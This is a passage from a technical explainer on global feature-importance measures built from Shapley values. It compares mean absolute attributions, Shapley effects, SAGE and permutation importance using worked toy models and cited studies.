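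Interactions can also reverse a feature's direction from row to row. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, where both features are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected prediction at 0, so each feature gets half of the prediction:

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12 x_1 x_2.$$

When $x_1 = 1$, its attribution is +1/2 if $x_2 = 1$ and −1/2 if $x_2 = -1$. The slope of this attribution against $x_1$ is zero over all rows, but +1/2 among rows with $x_2 = 1$ and −1/2 among rows with $x_2 = -1$. The slopes within these two groups still understate the effect of changing $x_1$ alone. With $x_2$ held at 1, the prediction rises by one unit for each unit of $x_1$, but the Shapley value attributes half of that rise to $x_2$ because it splits the interaction equally.

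A slope near zero can therefore have several explanations, and the dependence plot helps to distinguish them. For $x^2$, the dots form a single curve. For $x_1 x_2$, they spread vertically at each value of $x_1$, and colouring them by $x_2$ shows two lines that cross.

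## What the mean absolute attribution measures

To measure how much a feature moves predictions in either direction, practitioners drop the signs of its attributions before they average. Over $m$ explained rows, the mean absolute attribution of feature $i$ is

$$I_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |\phi_i(x^j)|.$$

In Model B, Fever's attributions for the four patients are 30, 10, −30 and −10, so its mean absolute attribution is 80/4 = 20. Cough's are 35, −35, 15 and −15, which gives 100/4 = 25. The SHAP software ranks features by mean absolute attribution by default, according to its documentation pages *beeswarm plot* and *heatmap plot*.

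Fever's mean absolute attribution of 20 is the average size, ignoring sign, of its contribution to the difference between a patient's prediction and the mean prediction of 25. For individual patients, the absolute value is either 10 or 30. Adding or removing a fever changes the prediction by 80 points for patients with a cough and by 0 for the others. The average change is 40 points, so the 20 does not measure the effect of changing the feature.

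A feature's upward and downward attributions cancel because its signed average is zero. Over the four patients, fever's upward attributions total +40 and its downward attributions total −40, so each direction accounts for half of fever's mean absolute attribution.

The mean absolute attribution is in the units of the prediction, so an analyst can compare a feature measured in years with one measured in millimetres. Comparing attributions across models that predict different outcomes is harder. In *CIMLA*, Dibaeinia and Sinha (2023) train a separate model for each gene's activity and want to rank influences across all the genes. They first rescale every gene's activity to a variance of one, which makes the attributions roughly comparable, though they note that this is not mathematically guaranteed.

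### From standard deviations to absolute values

The first proposal, by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, measured a feature's importance by what they described as the standard deviation of its attributions. They drew it as a grey line on a plot of the feature's average attribution at each of its values. They tried this on artificial data in which three of five features determined the class. For a decision tree, those three had equally high importance and the other two had almost none. For a neural network that predicted about as well, the two irrelevant features had a little importance because the network had slightly overfitted the data. The measure therefore reflected what each model had learned, including its mistakes.

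Their algorithm computes a somewhat different quantity. It replaces a feature's value in many rows with one fixed value and takes the standard deviation of the resulting changes in the prediction. In a linear model, this equals the standard deviation of the attributions. For Fever in Model B, however, the algorithm gives 34.6, while the standard deviation of the attributions is 22.4.

Lundberg and colleagues switched to the mean magnitude in 2018. They argued for it by comparing it with three older measures for trees, using Models A and B. Model A predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 points for a cough. A good measure should therefore give Cough at least as much importance in B as in A, and it should rank Cough above Fever in B.

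The older measures are gain (how much the splits on a feature reduce the training error), split count, and permutation (how much the error grows when someone shuffles the feature's values). Lundberg and colleagues assume that each leaf has the same number of patients and that the predictions match the outcomes exactly. The results below use mean squared error.

| Measure | Model A, Fever | Model A, Cough | Model B, Fever | Model B, Cough |
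|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Permutation | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |

Gain and split count both fail. Model A splits on Fever first, which lowers the squared error from 1,200 to 800, and the splits on Cough then remove the remaining 800. Gain therefore attributes most of the benefit of knowing both symptoms to whichever feature the tree uses second. Model B splits on Cough first, so Cough's gain falls from 800 to 625 even though the model now responds more strongly to coughs. Split count also favors the second feature, because each tree has one split at the root and two below it. One of the lower splits separates patients whose predictions differ only by a rounding error.

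Lundberg and colleagues call gain and split count inconsistent, and argue that we can't reliably compare features without consistency. The consistency theorem, however, covers single attributions, not averages of their absolute values. In this example, cough's contributions have the same sign in both orders for each patient, and each is 5 points larger in size in Model B, so all four absolute attributions rise by 5, and so does their mean. But if a feature's contributions to one prediction have mixed signs, they can all grow in size while the attribution shrinks. For example, contributions of −1 and +3 average +1, but −3 and +4 average only +0.5.

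The comparison is good evidence against gain and split count. It gives no reason to prefer mean absolute values to the standard deviation of the attributions, which would also pass. Cough's standard deviation rises from 22.4 in Model A to 26.9 in Model B, while Fever's stays at 22.4. Permutation passes as well, but it measures a feature's effect on the model's error rather than on its predictions.

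### Linear and additive models

In a linear model, the marginal attribution is $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$. The coefficient is the same in every row, so we can take it out of the average:

$$I_i = E\big[\,|\beta_i (X_i - E[X_i])|\,\big] = |\beta_i| \; E\big[\,|X_i - E[X_i]|\,\big].$$

The second factor is the feature's mean absolute deviation, its average distance from its mean. Changing a feature's units doesn't change the product. If we record height in metres instead of centimetres, the deviation becomes a hundred times smaller and the coefficient a hundred times larger.

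Statisticians have long compared features by their standardised coefficients, which are the coefficients the model would have if every feature had a standard deviation of one. The magnitude of a standardised coefficient is $|\beta_i|$ times the feature's standard deviation, where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient in the original units. (Some definitions also divide by the standard deviation of the outcome, which doesn't affect the ranking.) The mean absolute attribution differs only in using the feature's mean absolute deviation instead of its standard deviation, and how much that matters depends on the shape of the feature's distribution.

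| Distribution of the feature | Mean absolute deviation divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Two equally common values | 1.00 |
| Uniform | 0.87 |
| Normal | 0.80 |
| Exponential | 0.74 |
| Yes or no, with 1% yes | 0.20 |

If all the features are normally distributed, every mean absolute attribution is 0.80 times the standardised coefficient, so the two rankings are identical. With a mixture of uniform, normal and exponential features, the rankings can differ only when two features are close in importance. A rare yes-or-no feature can be ranked differently even when it is not close to another feature.

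Both measures depend on the data as well as the model. Främling (2023) objects to this in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*. In decision theory, a feature's importance is how much changing it can change the outcome, which in a linear model is its weight. Attributions measure influence relative to a reference level, and Främling questions whether we can estimate importance from them at all. In Främling's example, a student's average grade weights each course by its credits. Those credits are the course's importance, and its influence appears only when we compare the student with other students.

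Suppose one course has 20 credits and another has 10, so their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Marks in the large course are typically 3 points from the average, and marks in the small one 12 points. The mean absolute attributions are then 2 and 4, so the small course ranks first. This order is right for explaining why students' average grades differ, but wrong for a student deciding which course to work harder for. Främling's objection is therefore a good reason not to use the ranking as a guide to action, but it doesn't make the ranking wrong as a description of what moves predictions in a given population.

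The linear formula extends to additive models, in which each feature has its own curve and the prediction is the sum, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$. The marginal attribution is the height of the curve minus its average height, $f_i(x_i) - E[f_i(X_i)]$, so its mean absolute value is the curve's average distance from its mean. In the earlier example from *φ-Table*, with $f = (x_1^2 - 1) + x_2$ and standard normal features, the mean absolute attributions are 0.97 for the U-shaped effect of $x_1$ and 0.80 for the linear effect of $x_2$.

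### Rare features and squared attributions

We can square the attributions instead of taking their absolute values. The mean squared attribution is in squared units, so analysts usually take its square root, the root mean square. Since a feature's attributions average zero, the root mean square equals their standard deviation, which is Štrumbelj and Kononenko's measure.

The two measures are related by

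$$E[\phi_i^2] = \big(E|\phi_i|\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(|\phi_i|\big).$$

The root mean square is therefore never smaller than the mean absolute attribution, and the gap is largest when a feature matters a lot in some rows and little in others. For Fever, the mean square is $500 = 20^2 + 100$, where 20 is the mean absolute attribution and 100 is the variance of the absolute values 30, 10, 30 and 10.

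A linear model might have two yes-or-no features. One is present in 1% of rows and adds 10 to the prediction. The other is present in half the rows and adds 0.6.

| | Rare feature | Common feature |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution when present | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| Attribution when absent | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.198 | 0.3 |
| Root mean square | 0.995 | 0.3 |
| Largest absolute attribution | 9.9 | 0.3 |

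The common feature ranks first by mean absolute attribution, but the rare feature ranks first by root mean square, with a value more than three times the common feature's. Half of the rare feature's mean absolute attribution of 0.198 comes from the 99% of rows that don't have the feature, where its attribution is −0.1.

For a yes-or-no feature with frequency $p$, the mean absolute attribution is $2p(1-p)|\beta|$ and the root mean square is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,|\beta|$. When $p$ is small, halving $p$ roughly halves the mean absolute attribution but lowers the root mean square by only about 30%. With a coefficient of 10, the rare feature would rank above the common one once its frequency exceeded about 1.5% by mean absolute attribution, or 0.09% by root mean square.

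SHAP's documentation notes that the default order favours broad average impact over rare but large impacts, and suggests sorting by the largest absolute attribution to find features that matter a lot for individual people. That order would put the rare feature far ahead, but it depends on a single row for each feature, so one unusual record or badly estimated attribution can change it.

Dibaeinia and Sinha prefer the root mean square attribution to the mean absolute attribution because, in a linear model whose features have a variance of one, it equals the absolute coefficient, the usual measure of importance. This is a weak argument for it. With normal features, the mean absolute attribution is 0.80 times the root mean square, so both rank the features in the same order. Where the rankings do differ, as with rare features, we can't tell which one we need from the fact that one measure matches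 a convention.

The choice between absolute values and squares is better based on how much large attributions matter. One shift of 10 points counts as much as ten shifts of 1 point under absolute values, and ten times as much under squares. A retailer that wants to know what typically moves its sales forecasts will find the mean absolute attribution easier to interpret. A hospital may care more about a rare condition that changes a few patients' predicted risk by a lot, but a ranking by mean absolute attribution would put that condition near the bottom. Both measures use the same attributions, so reporting both takes almost no extra computation.

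### Why the values do not add up

For each patient, the attributions sum to the prediction minus the mean prediction, but their absolute values need not sum to the size of that difference. In Model B, the mean absolute attributions sum to 20 + 25 = 45, while predictions are on average 32.5 points from their mean.

| Patient | Fever attribution | Cough attribution | Sum of absolute attributions | Distance of prediction from mean |
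|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 30 | 35 | 65 | 65 |
| Fever only | 10 | −35 | 45 | 25 |
| Cough only | −30 | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| Neither | −10 | −15 | 25 | 25 |
| Average | | | 45 | 32.5 |

The two columns agree for patients whose attributions have the same sign. For the other two patients, one symptom's attribution offsets part of the other's, but both count in full once we remove the signs. The sum is therefore always at least as large as the average distance of the predictions from their mean.

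The gap between the sum of the mean absolute attributions and the average distance of a prediction from the mean prediction grows with the number of features, because positive and negative attributions offset each other within each row. In a linear model with 100 independent, normally distributed features that contribute equally, the sum is ten times that distance.

Charts that convert the values to percentages hide this. In Model B, Fever would get 44% and Cough 56%, but these are percentages of 45, which is not the spread of the predictions or any other familiar property of the model. The ratio of 20 to 25 is still meaningful, but reporting the two values in points is clearer.

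The same problem arises when an analyst wants one value for several columns, such as latitude and longitude, or the yes-or-no columns that encode a single category. Adding the columns' mean absolute attributions overstates their joint role whenever their attributions have opposite signs in some rows. The analyst can avoid this by adding the signed attributions within each row before taking absolute values and averaging. For Fever and Cough together, this gives 32.5, which equals the mean absolute difference between each prediction and the mean prediction because the group contains every feature.

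Mean absolute attributions also don't always add up across models. Model B is the sum of a model that returns 80 when both symptoms are present and one that returns 10 for a cough. Cough's mean absolute attributions in these two models are 20 and 5, and in Model B they happen to add up to 25. If a cough subtracted 10 points instead, the two values would still be 20 and 5, but cough's mean absolute attribution in the combined model would be 15. An analyst can add up attributions from the trees of an ensemble, but has to do so before taking absolute values.

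Mean squared attributions do better here, though not perfectly. In an additive model with independent features, they sum to the variance of the predictions. In Model B they are 500 and 725, which sum to 1,225, while the variance is 1,425. The missing 200 comes from the interaction between the symptoms. The interaction is +20 or −20 for every patient, so its variance is 400. Each feature is credited with half of the interaction, +10 or −10, which adds 100 to its mean square, so the two features together account for only 200 of the 400. Other importance measures divide the variance itself, so their values sum to all of it.

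### Interactions that disappear

Absolute values can hide interactions altogether. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* writes the model as a sum of main effects, which depend on one feature each, and interactions, which depend on two or more. A marginal attribution is the feature's main effect plus its equal share of every interaction it takes part in:

$$\phi_i = m_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{j} m_{ij} + \tfrac13 \sum_{j<k} m_{ijk} + \dots$$

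The sums run over the other features. These terms can have opposite signs, and they combine before we take the absolute value.

Take $f = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, where the features are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. The main effect of the first feature is $x_1$, and its half of the interaction is $x_1x_2$.

| Row $(x_1, x_2)$ | Main effect of $x_1$ | Half of the interaction | Attribution of $x_1$ |
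|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both components have a mean absolute size of 1, and so does their sum. The model $f = x_1 + x_2$, which has no interaction, gives the same result. Mean absolute attributions can therefore be the same whether the effect of $x_1$ depends heavily on $x_2$ or not at all.

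This also happens in Model B. Each of Fever's attributions is the sum of a main effect of 20 points up or down and an interaction share of 10 points up or down. The interaction share makes half of the absolute attributions 10 points larger and the other half 10 points smaller, so their average stays at 20. An additive model that predicts 70 for both symptoms, 20 for fever only, 30 for cough only and −20 for neither would also give mean absolute attributions of 20 for Fever and 25 for Cough.

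When features are independent, the average attribution among rows with the same value of $x_i$ is the main effect at that value. Interactions therefore can't bring the mean absolute attribution below the mean absolute size of the main effect, though they may fail to raise it. They always increase the mean squared attribution in this setting, because the components are uncorrelated and their mean squares add up. For $x_1$ in the table, the root mean square is 1.41 with the interaction and 1 without it.

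The remedy that *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* proposes is to take the absolute value of each component before adding them:

$$E\Big[\,|m_i| + \tfrac12 \sum_j |m_{ij}| + \tfrac13 \sum_{j<k} |m_{ijk}| + \dots \Big].$$

This gives 2 for $x_1$ in the table, and 30 for Fever and 35 for Cough in Model B. Analysts can also report the components separately. The paper does this for boosted trees fitted to data from $x_1 + x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_2x_3x_4$. By mean absolute attribution, $x_1$ and $x_3$ were about equally important, with $x_2$ and $x_4$ below them. The components showed that $x_1$ had only a main effect, $x_2$ and $x_4$ had only interaction effects, and $x_3$ had both.

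In data on bicycle rentals, whether a day was a working day had no main effect on the predictions but interacted strongly with the hour. On working days, more people rented bicycles in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. A planner who saw only the feature's rank would not know that it shifts demand between hours.

The number of possible components in the alternative doubles with every added feature, so an exact calculation is practical only for models that combine a few features at a time, such as ensembles of shallow trees. The alternative also doesn't give the average size of a feature's attributions. In Model B, it gives Fever 30, Fever's largest absolute attribution for any patient. The paper acknowledges that its proposal still needs theoretical support.

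### Does the measure need a theory?

Kelen and colleagues make the same complaint about the mean absolute attribution, which they say has no theoretical foundation, making it hard to reason formally about its behaviour. They propose applying the Shapley formula to squared errors instead, so that the averages measure how much each feature reduces the error.

The axioms behind Shapley values don't lead to the mean absolute attribution. Two of the four properties hold in a weaker form. With the marginal version, a feature that the model never uses gets zero, and two features that are interchangeable in both the model and the data get the same value. Efficiency and additivity fail, as the sums above show. The argument that Shapley values are the only fair division therefore doesn't justify ranking features by mean absolute attribution, because the uniqueness theorem covers only the individual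 attributions.

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) criticize those individual attributions. They argue that when an importance measure divides the variance of the output, we can read its values as percentages, but that it is less clear what an attribution tells us about one particular prediction. A feature's contributions may cancel within a single attribution, and the attribution may reflect parts of the model that the prediction doesn't use.

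Their example of the second problem is a model with independent features that returns $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ when $x_6$ is negative and $a_3x_3 + a_4x_4$ when it is positive. In a row where $x_6$ is negative, changing $x_3$ has no effect on the prediction, yet $x_3$ generally gets a non-zero attribution. If $x_6$ is positive half the time, the attribution to $x_3$ is a quarter of $a_3(x_3 - E[X_3])$ when $x_6$ is negative and three quarters of it when $x_6$ is positive.

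This is a fair criticism of the attributions as local explanations, but it matters little for their mean absolute value. For $x_3$, that value is half of $|a_3|$ times the mean absolute deviation of $x_3$. We would get the same result by giving $x_3$ its full linear contribution in the half of the rows that use it and zero in the rest.

The main argument for the mean absolute attribution is that it is easy to interpret. "Cough typically accounts for 25 points, up or down" is a statement about the model's output that a doctor can relate to the risk scores on a patient's chart. A mean squared attribution of 725 squared points is harder to use, and its square root, 26.9, is a standard deviation rather than a plain average. In linear models, the mean absolute attribution reduces to the size of a feature's coefficient times the feature's spread, as analysts would expect. In additive models, it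 gives the typical size of each feature's effect. The measure can be a correct description without an axiom to support it, provided nobody treats it as dividing up some total.

The defence is weaker when interactions are strong, because the average may not change at all when an interaction appears. *InstaSHAP* suggests training an additive model as a check, either on the same data or to reproduce the original model's predictions. If the additive model does as well as the original, Shapley values can generally represent the effects in that dataset. If it does clearly worse, interactions matter, and the analyst should report them separately instead of relying on one number per feature.

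## Influence on predictions is not predictive value

The mean absolute attribution measures how far a feature typically moves a model's predictions. Its calculation doesn't use the actual outcomes, so a feature can score highly even if using it makes the predictions worse.

Suppose an outcome $y$ is independent of a standard normal feature $x$, but a model predicts $0.5x$. A regression on a handful of rows can easily produce such a slope by chance. The mean prediction is zero and the attribution of $x$ is $0.5x$, so its mean absolute attribution is 0.40. On new data, the expected squared error is

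$$E\big[(y - 0.5x)^2\big] = E[y^2] + 0.25.$$

Predicting zero for every row would give an error of $E[y^2]$, so using the feature $x$ raises the error by 0.25. The feature makes the predictions less accurate even though it moves them by 0.40 on average and accounts for all of their variance, which is also 0.25.

The problem would not show up in the training data. A least-squares line fits its training rows at least as well as a constant does, so the feature would seem to help on those rows. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) shows a similar effect in Titanic passenger data. Passenger ID, an arbitrary number, got a non-zero SHAP importance score in a random forest, an ensemble in which each tree learns from a random sample of the rows. This happened partly because the score combined rows that a tree had learned from with rows that it had not.

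### Dividing the variance

To measure how much of the predictions' variance each feature accounts for, we can apply the Shapley formula to the variance itself. The value of a coalition $S$ is then the variance, across rows, of the expected prediction given the features in $S$:

$$w(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[f(X) \mid X_S]\big).$$

The explained variance is zero when no feature is known and equals the full variance of the predictions when all are known. The statistician Art Owen derived the resulting Shapley values for independent features in 2014. Song, Nelson and Staum recommended them for dependent features in 2016 and called them Shapley effects. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, point out that Shapley effects can't be negative, because learning another feature's value never lowers the explained variance.

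In Model B, the expected scores have a variance of 400 when only Fever is known and 625 when only Cough is known. With both known, the variance is 1,425. The Shapley effects are therefore

$$\text{Fever: } \tfrac12\big[400 + (1425 - 625)\big] = 600, \qquad \text{Cough: } \tfrac12\big[625 + (1425 - 400)\big] = 825.$$

The values for Fever and Cough sum to 1,425, so Fever accounts for 42% of the variance and Cough for 58%. Percentages based on mean absolute attributions aren't shares of any such total.

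With independent features, a Shapley effect is the variance of the feature's main effect plus an equal share of the variance of each interaction it takes part in. Fever's Shapley effect is 600, which is the main effect's variance of 400 plus half of the interaction's variance of 400. In a linear model, this is $\beta_i^2$ times the feature's variance. Statisticians have used the same idea since 1980 to divide $R^2$, the share of an outcome's variance that a linear regression explains, among the features. They add the features to the regression in every possible order and average the increase in $R^2$ from each one.

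Like conditional attributions, Shapley effects can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. For $f = x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation 0.8, the effects are 0.68 for $x_1$ and 0.32 for $x_2$. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls this undesirable. I agree if the goal is to know which inputs the function uses, but $x_2$ does carry information about the predictions.

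### The link to individual attributions

Shapley effects look like a separate method, but we can calculate them from conditional attributions. Recall that $v_x(S)$ is the average prediction among rows that share the known values of row $x$. Therefore

$$E\big[v_X(S)\,f(X)\big] = E\big[v_X(S)^2\big].$$

Both $v_X(S)$ and $f(X)$ average to the mean prediction $\mu$. Subtracting $\mu^2$ from each side gives

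$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(v_X(S), f(X)\big) = \mathrm{Var}\big(v_X(S)\big) = w(S).$$

The explained variance of every coalition is thus a covariance with the prediction. With $p_S$ for the Shapley weights, we can then move the Shapley formula inside the covariance:

$$\sum_S p_S\big[w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_S p_S\big[v_X(S \cup \{i\}) - v_X(S)\big],\, f(X)\Big) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i(X), f(X)\big).$$

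The left side is the Shapley effect of feature $i$, so it equals the covariance between the feature's attribution and the prediction. To calculate it, we multiply each row's attribution by its prediction's distance from the mean, keep the signs, and average. For Fever in Model B, this gives

$$\tfrac14\big[30 \cdot 65 + 10 \cdot (-25) + (-30)(-15) + (-10)(-25)\big] = 600.$$

The patient with only a fever lowers the result for Fever, because Fever's attribution for that patient is positive while the prediction is below the mean. The same calculation for Cough gives 825.

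This recovers the 200 points of variance that the mean squared attributions leave out. Squaring an attribution counts only a quarter of the interaction's variance, but multiplying it by the prediction counts half, because the prediction contains the whole interaction.

The marginal covariances also sum to the variance of the predictions, by efficiency. But when features are dependent, they generally differ from Shapley effects and can be negative. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are normal, with standard deviations 1 and 2 and correlation −0.8. The marginal covariances are −0.6 and 2.4, while the Shapley effects are 0.36 and 1.44. Both pairs sum to the variance of 1.8. Although −0.6 can't be read as a share of the variance, it does describe the role of $x_1$ in the formula, which is mostly to offset part of the larger movement in $x_2$.

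Mase and colleagues divide Shapley effects among the rows differently, by applying the Shapley formula for each row to the squared distance between $v_x(S)$ and the mean prediction. In Model B, Fever gets 2,000 for the patient with both symptoms, 0 for the one with only a cough, and 200 for each of the other two. The four values also average 600.

### Dividing the improvement in accuracy

None of these calculations uses the actual outcomes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, bring them in with a method called SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance. It needs a loss function $\ell$, such as the squared error, which measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. The value of a coalition is the amount by which knowing its features reduces the average loss:

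$$E\big[\ell(\mu, Y)\big] - E\big[\ell(v_X(S), Y)\big].$$

SAGE values are the Shapley values of this game. They sum to the loss from always predicting $\mu$ minus the loss of the full model. A feature that makes the model less accurate can get a negative value. For example, $x$ gets −0.25 in the overfitted regression.

For squared error, the covariance identity shows how SAGE values relate to attributions. In the conditional version, $v_X(S)$ averages $\mu$, so the value of a coalition becomes $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(v_X(S), Y) - \mathrm{Var}(v_X(S))$. Applying the Shapley formula to both terms gives

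$$\text{SAGE}_i = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i, Y) - \mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i, f) = \mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i, f) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i, Y - f).$$

A SAGE value is therefore the feature's Shapley effect plus twice the covariance between its attributions and the model's errors. In an overfitted model, predictions tend to be too high when attributions are high, so the second term is negative. For $f = 0.5x$, the Shapley effect is 0.25 and the second term is −0.5.

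Covert and colleagues state that the two measures are equal only for squared error and a model that predicts the true average outcome for every row. The formula shows that a weaker condition is enough, namely that each feature's attributions are uncorrelated with the errors. For example, if $y = x + x^2$ and $x$ is standard normal, the model $f = x$ wrongly omits the $x^2$ term, but its Shapley effect and SAGE value are both 1.

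Now suppose fever has no effect on patients' true risk. Patients with a cough have a true score of 50 and the others have 0, but a hospital still uses Model B.

| | Fever | Cough | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Shapley effect | 600 | 825 | 1,425 |
| SAGE value | −600 | 425 | −175 |

The first two lines are the same as before because the model has not changed. The SAGE values show that Fever increases the error more than Cough reduces it. The model's mean squared error is 800, while predicting 25 for everyone would give 625.

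Kelen and colleagues start from the problem that signed Shapley values average to zero, and arrive at nearly the same measure as SAGE. They replace the expected prediction in the Shapley formula with its squared error for each row, $(y - v_x(S))^2$. Unlike the average expected prediction, the average squared error depends on which features are known. If Model B's predictions match the outcomes exactly, the error averages 1,425 with no features known, 1,025 with Fever, 800 with Cough and 0 with both. The signed averages are then −600 for Fever and −825 for Cough. These are the SAGE values with the signs reversed, because a useful feature lowers the error.

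A positive contribution to an individual row's squared error means that learning the feature made that prediction worse. For the patient with only a cough, whose score is 10, learning about the cough first raises the expected score from 25 to 50, further from the true score. Cough contributes +675 to this patient's squared error, and Fever contributes −900.

The Titanic study used a simpler correction, multiplying each attribution by the outcome before averaging. Because attributions average roughly zero, the result is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i, Y)$, the first covariance in the SAGE formula. The spurious credit for passenger ID disappeared in the rows a tree had not been trained on.

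### Comparison with permutation importance

Permutation importance also measures accuracy, as the rise in the loss after shuffling one feature's values:

$$E\big[\ell(f(X'_i, X_{-i}), Y)\big] - E\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big],$$

where $X'_i$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-i}$ stands for the others. In the overfitted regression, this is zero on new data. Shuffling replaces one irrelevant number with another, and the model responds to both in the same way. Permutation importance correctly shows that $x$ contains no useful information, but it misses the harm that SAGE detects by averaging the feature out.

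If Model B's predictions match the outcomes exactly, averaging out Fever alone raises the squared error by 800, and averaging out Cough alone raises it by 1,025. Shuffling doubles these figures to the 1,600 and 2,050 given earlier, because the model then uses a wrong value instead of none. The original figures sum to 1,825, 400 more than the variance of the outcomes, because each includes the full interaction between Fever and Cough.

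If we instead measure what each feature explains alone, we get 400 and 625, which leave out the interaction. Fever's SAGE value of 600 is halfway between the 400 it explains alone and the 800 it adds once Cough is known. Covert and colleagues also point out that if we retrain a model without one of two identical features, its accuracy stays the same, so both features seem unimportant even if the information they share is essential. SAGE avoids this by also measuring what each feature adds to coalitions that contain neither.

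Shuffling correlated features creates unrealistic rows, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that this makes permutation methods misleading for flexible models. SAGE's definition uses the conditional version, but Covert and colleagues estimate it with the marginal version, which also runs the model on unrealistic rows.

### Tests of SAGE

Covert and colleagues tested how well the importance scores predict the performance of other models. For each of five datasets, they drew random subsets of the features (1,500 for images of handwritten digits and 5,000 for the others) and trained a new model on each subset. They correlated the new models' performance with the summed importance scores of the included features. Feature ablation, one of the alternatives, retrains the model without one feature at a time, and the single-feature method trains a model on each feature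 alone.

| Dataset | Features | SAGE | Permutation | Feature ablation | Single-feature models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 16 | 0.9937 | 0.9918 | 0.9779 | 0.9666 |
| Bicycle rentals | 12 | 0.9815 | 0.9798 | 0.9651 | 0.9587 |
| Credit quality | 20 | 0.9565 | 0.9571 | 0.2621 | 0.9542 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 50 | 0.8611 | 0.8581 | −0.0371 | 0.8718 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.4868 | 0.4855 | −0.4536 | 0.4865 |

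SAGE came first on three datasets and second on the other two, but its lead over permutation importance never exceeded 0.003. The results are good evidence against feature ablation but weak evidence for preferring SAGE to permutation importance. The varying subset sizes also make high correlations easier to get, because larger subsets tend to have both higher total importance and better performance. Only the bicycle data involved regression. The experiment didn't test the mean absolute attribution, so it doesn't show how much worse that method would have done.

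SAGE had a clearer advantage on the digit images when Covert and colleagues retrained models on only the highest-ranked pixels. It was the best method for finding important pixels, but single-feature models were best for finding unimportant ones. SAGE also helped locate data errors. When the researchers shifted the month by one in the bank data, or recorded call lengths in seconds or hours instead of minutes, the model became less accurate, and comparing SAGE values pointed to the corrupted feature.

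SAGE's speed is a practical advantage. The algorithm draws a random row and a random order of the features, reveals them one by one, and records each change in the loss. Explaining the loss of each row separately and averaging would give the same values, but in the experiments this took 100 to 10,000 times as many runs of the model.

### Importance for the best possible model

A low SAGE value may mean that a feature contains little information, or that this model makes poor use of it. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, remove the dependence on one model by defining the value of a coalition as the accuracy of the best possible model that uses only the coalition's features. In the overfitted regression, the best model ignores $x$, so $x$ has zero importance. No feature can have a negative value,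 because the best model can always ignore it.

Estimating these values exactly would require training a new model for every coalition. Williamson and Feng instead train models for a random sample of coalitions, with the sample size proportional to the number of rows in the data, and derive confidence intervals for the estimates. When they predicted deaths among intensive-care patients, different learning algorithms gave similar importance estimates, as we would hope if the estimates describe the patients rather than the algorithm.

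One purpose of using Shapley values to divide up predictive value is to help researchers decide which measurements to collect, but an average over all coalitions doesn't always answer that question. Two identical laboratory tests get equal shares of the credit for the information they provide, even though a hospital that already runs one would gain nothing from adding the other. If the rest of the data is fixed, researchers need to know how much adding the test to it would improve predictions. The Shapley average makes more sense when they don't yet know which other measurements they will have.

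### Are the global measures better founded?

Amoukou and Brunel, who criticize individual attributions, consider global measures such as Shapley effects much better founded. A coalition with a high explained variance predicts well, but a high expected prediction for one row doesn't show how well the known features explain that row. They also see no strong reason to average over every coalition, since many coalitions predict poorly. This objection applies to Shapley effects and SAGE as well.

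A proposed compromise, R-LOCO, measures how much the error for each row grows when each feature is left out. It then groups rows with similar results and gives every row its group's average, so each explanation describes a region of the data. In simulations with independent features, each method was scored by how many of the features active in a row's region it ranked at the top.

| Simulated model | R-LOCO | Individual Shapley values |
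|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | 97% | 41% |
| Piecewise with curved effects | 86% | 30% |
| Piecewise with interactions | 67% | 44% |

The 41% is hard to reconcile with the theory. The first model is the earlier example in which the sign of $x_6$ determines which two features are active, but with all coefficients equal to 1 and all features uniform between −1 and 1. A feature's exact attribution is then three quarters of its value if it is active and a quarter if it is inactive. Ranking $x_1$ to $x_4$ by absolute attribution should therefore put about 80% of the active features in the top two. The test also favours regional methods, because it treats the formula in use as given and leaves out $x_6$, which selects that formula.

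The covariance identity weakens the contrast between local and global measures. When features are independent, as Amoukou and Brunel assume, a Shapley effect equals the average over rows of the feature's attribution multiplied by the difference between the prediction and the mean prediction. For a single row, neither a higher nor a lower expected prediction is better, but multiplying by this difference sets a direction. Their objection to explaining single rows with attributions still stands, but it gives no reason to distrust global measures built from those attributions.

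### Choosing a measure

The right measure of importance depends on whether the question is about the model's behaviour, its accuracy or the data. In the overfitted regression, the answers to these questions differ widely.

| Measure | Question | Value for $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | How far does the feature typically move this model's predictions? | 0.40 |
| Shapley effect | How much of the predictions' variance does it account for? | 0.25 |
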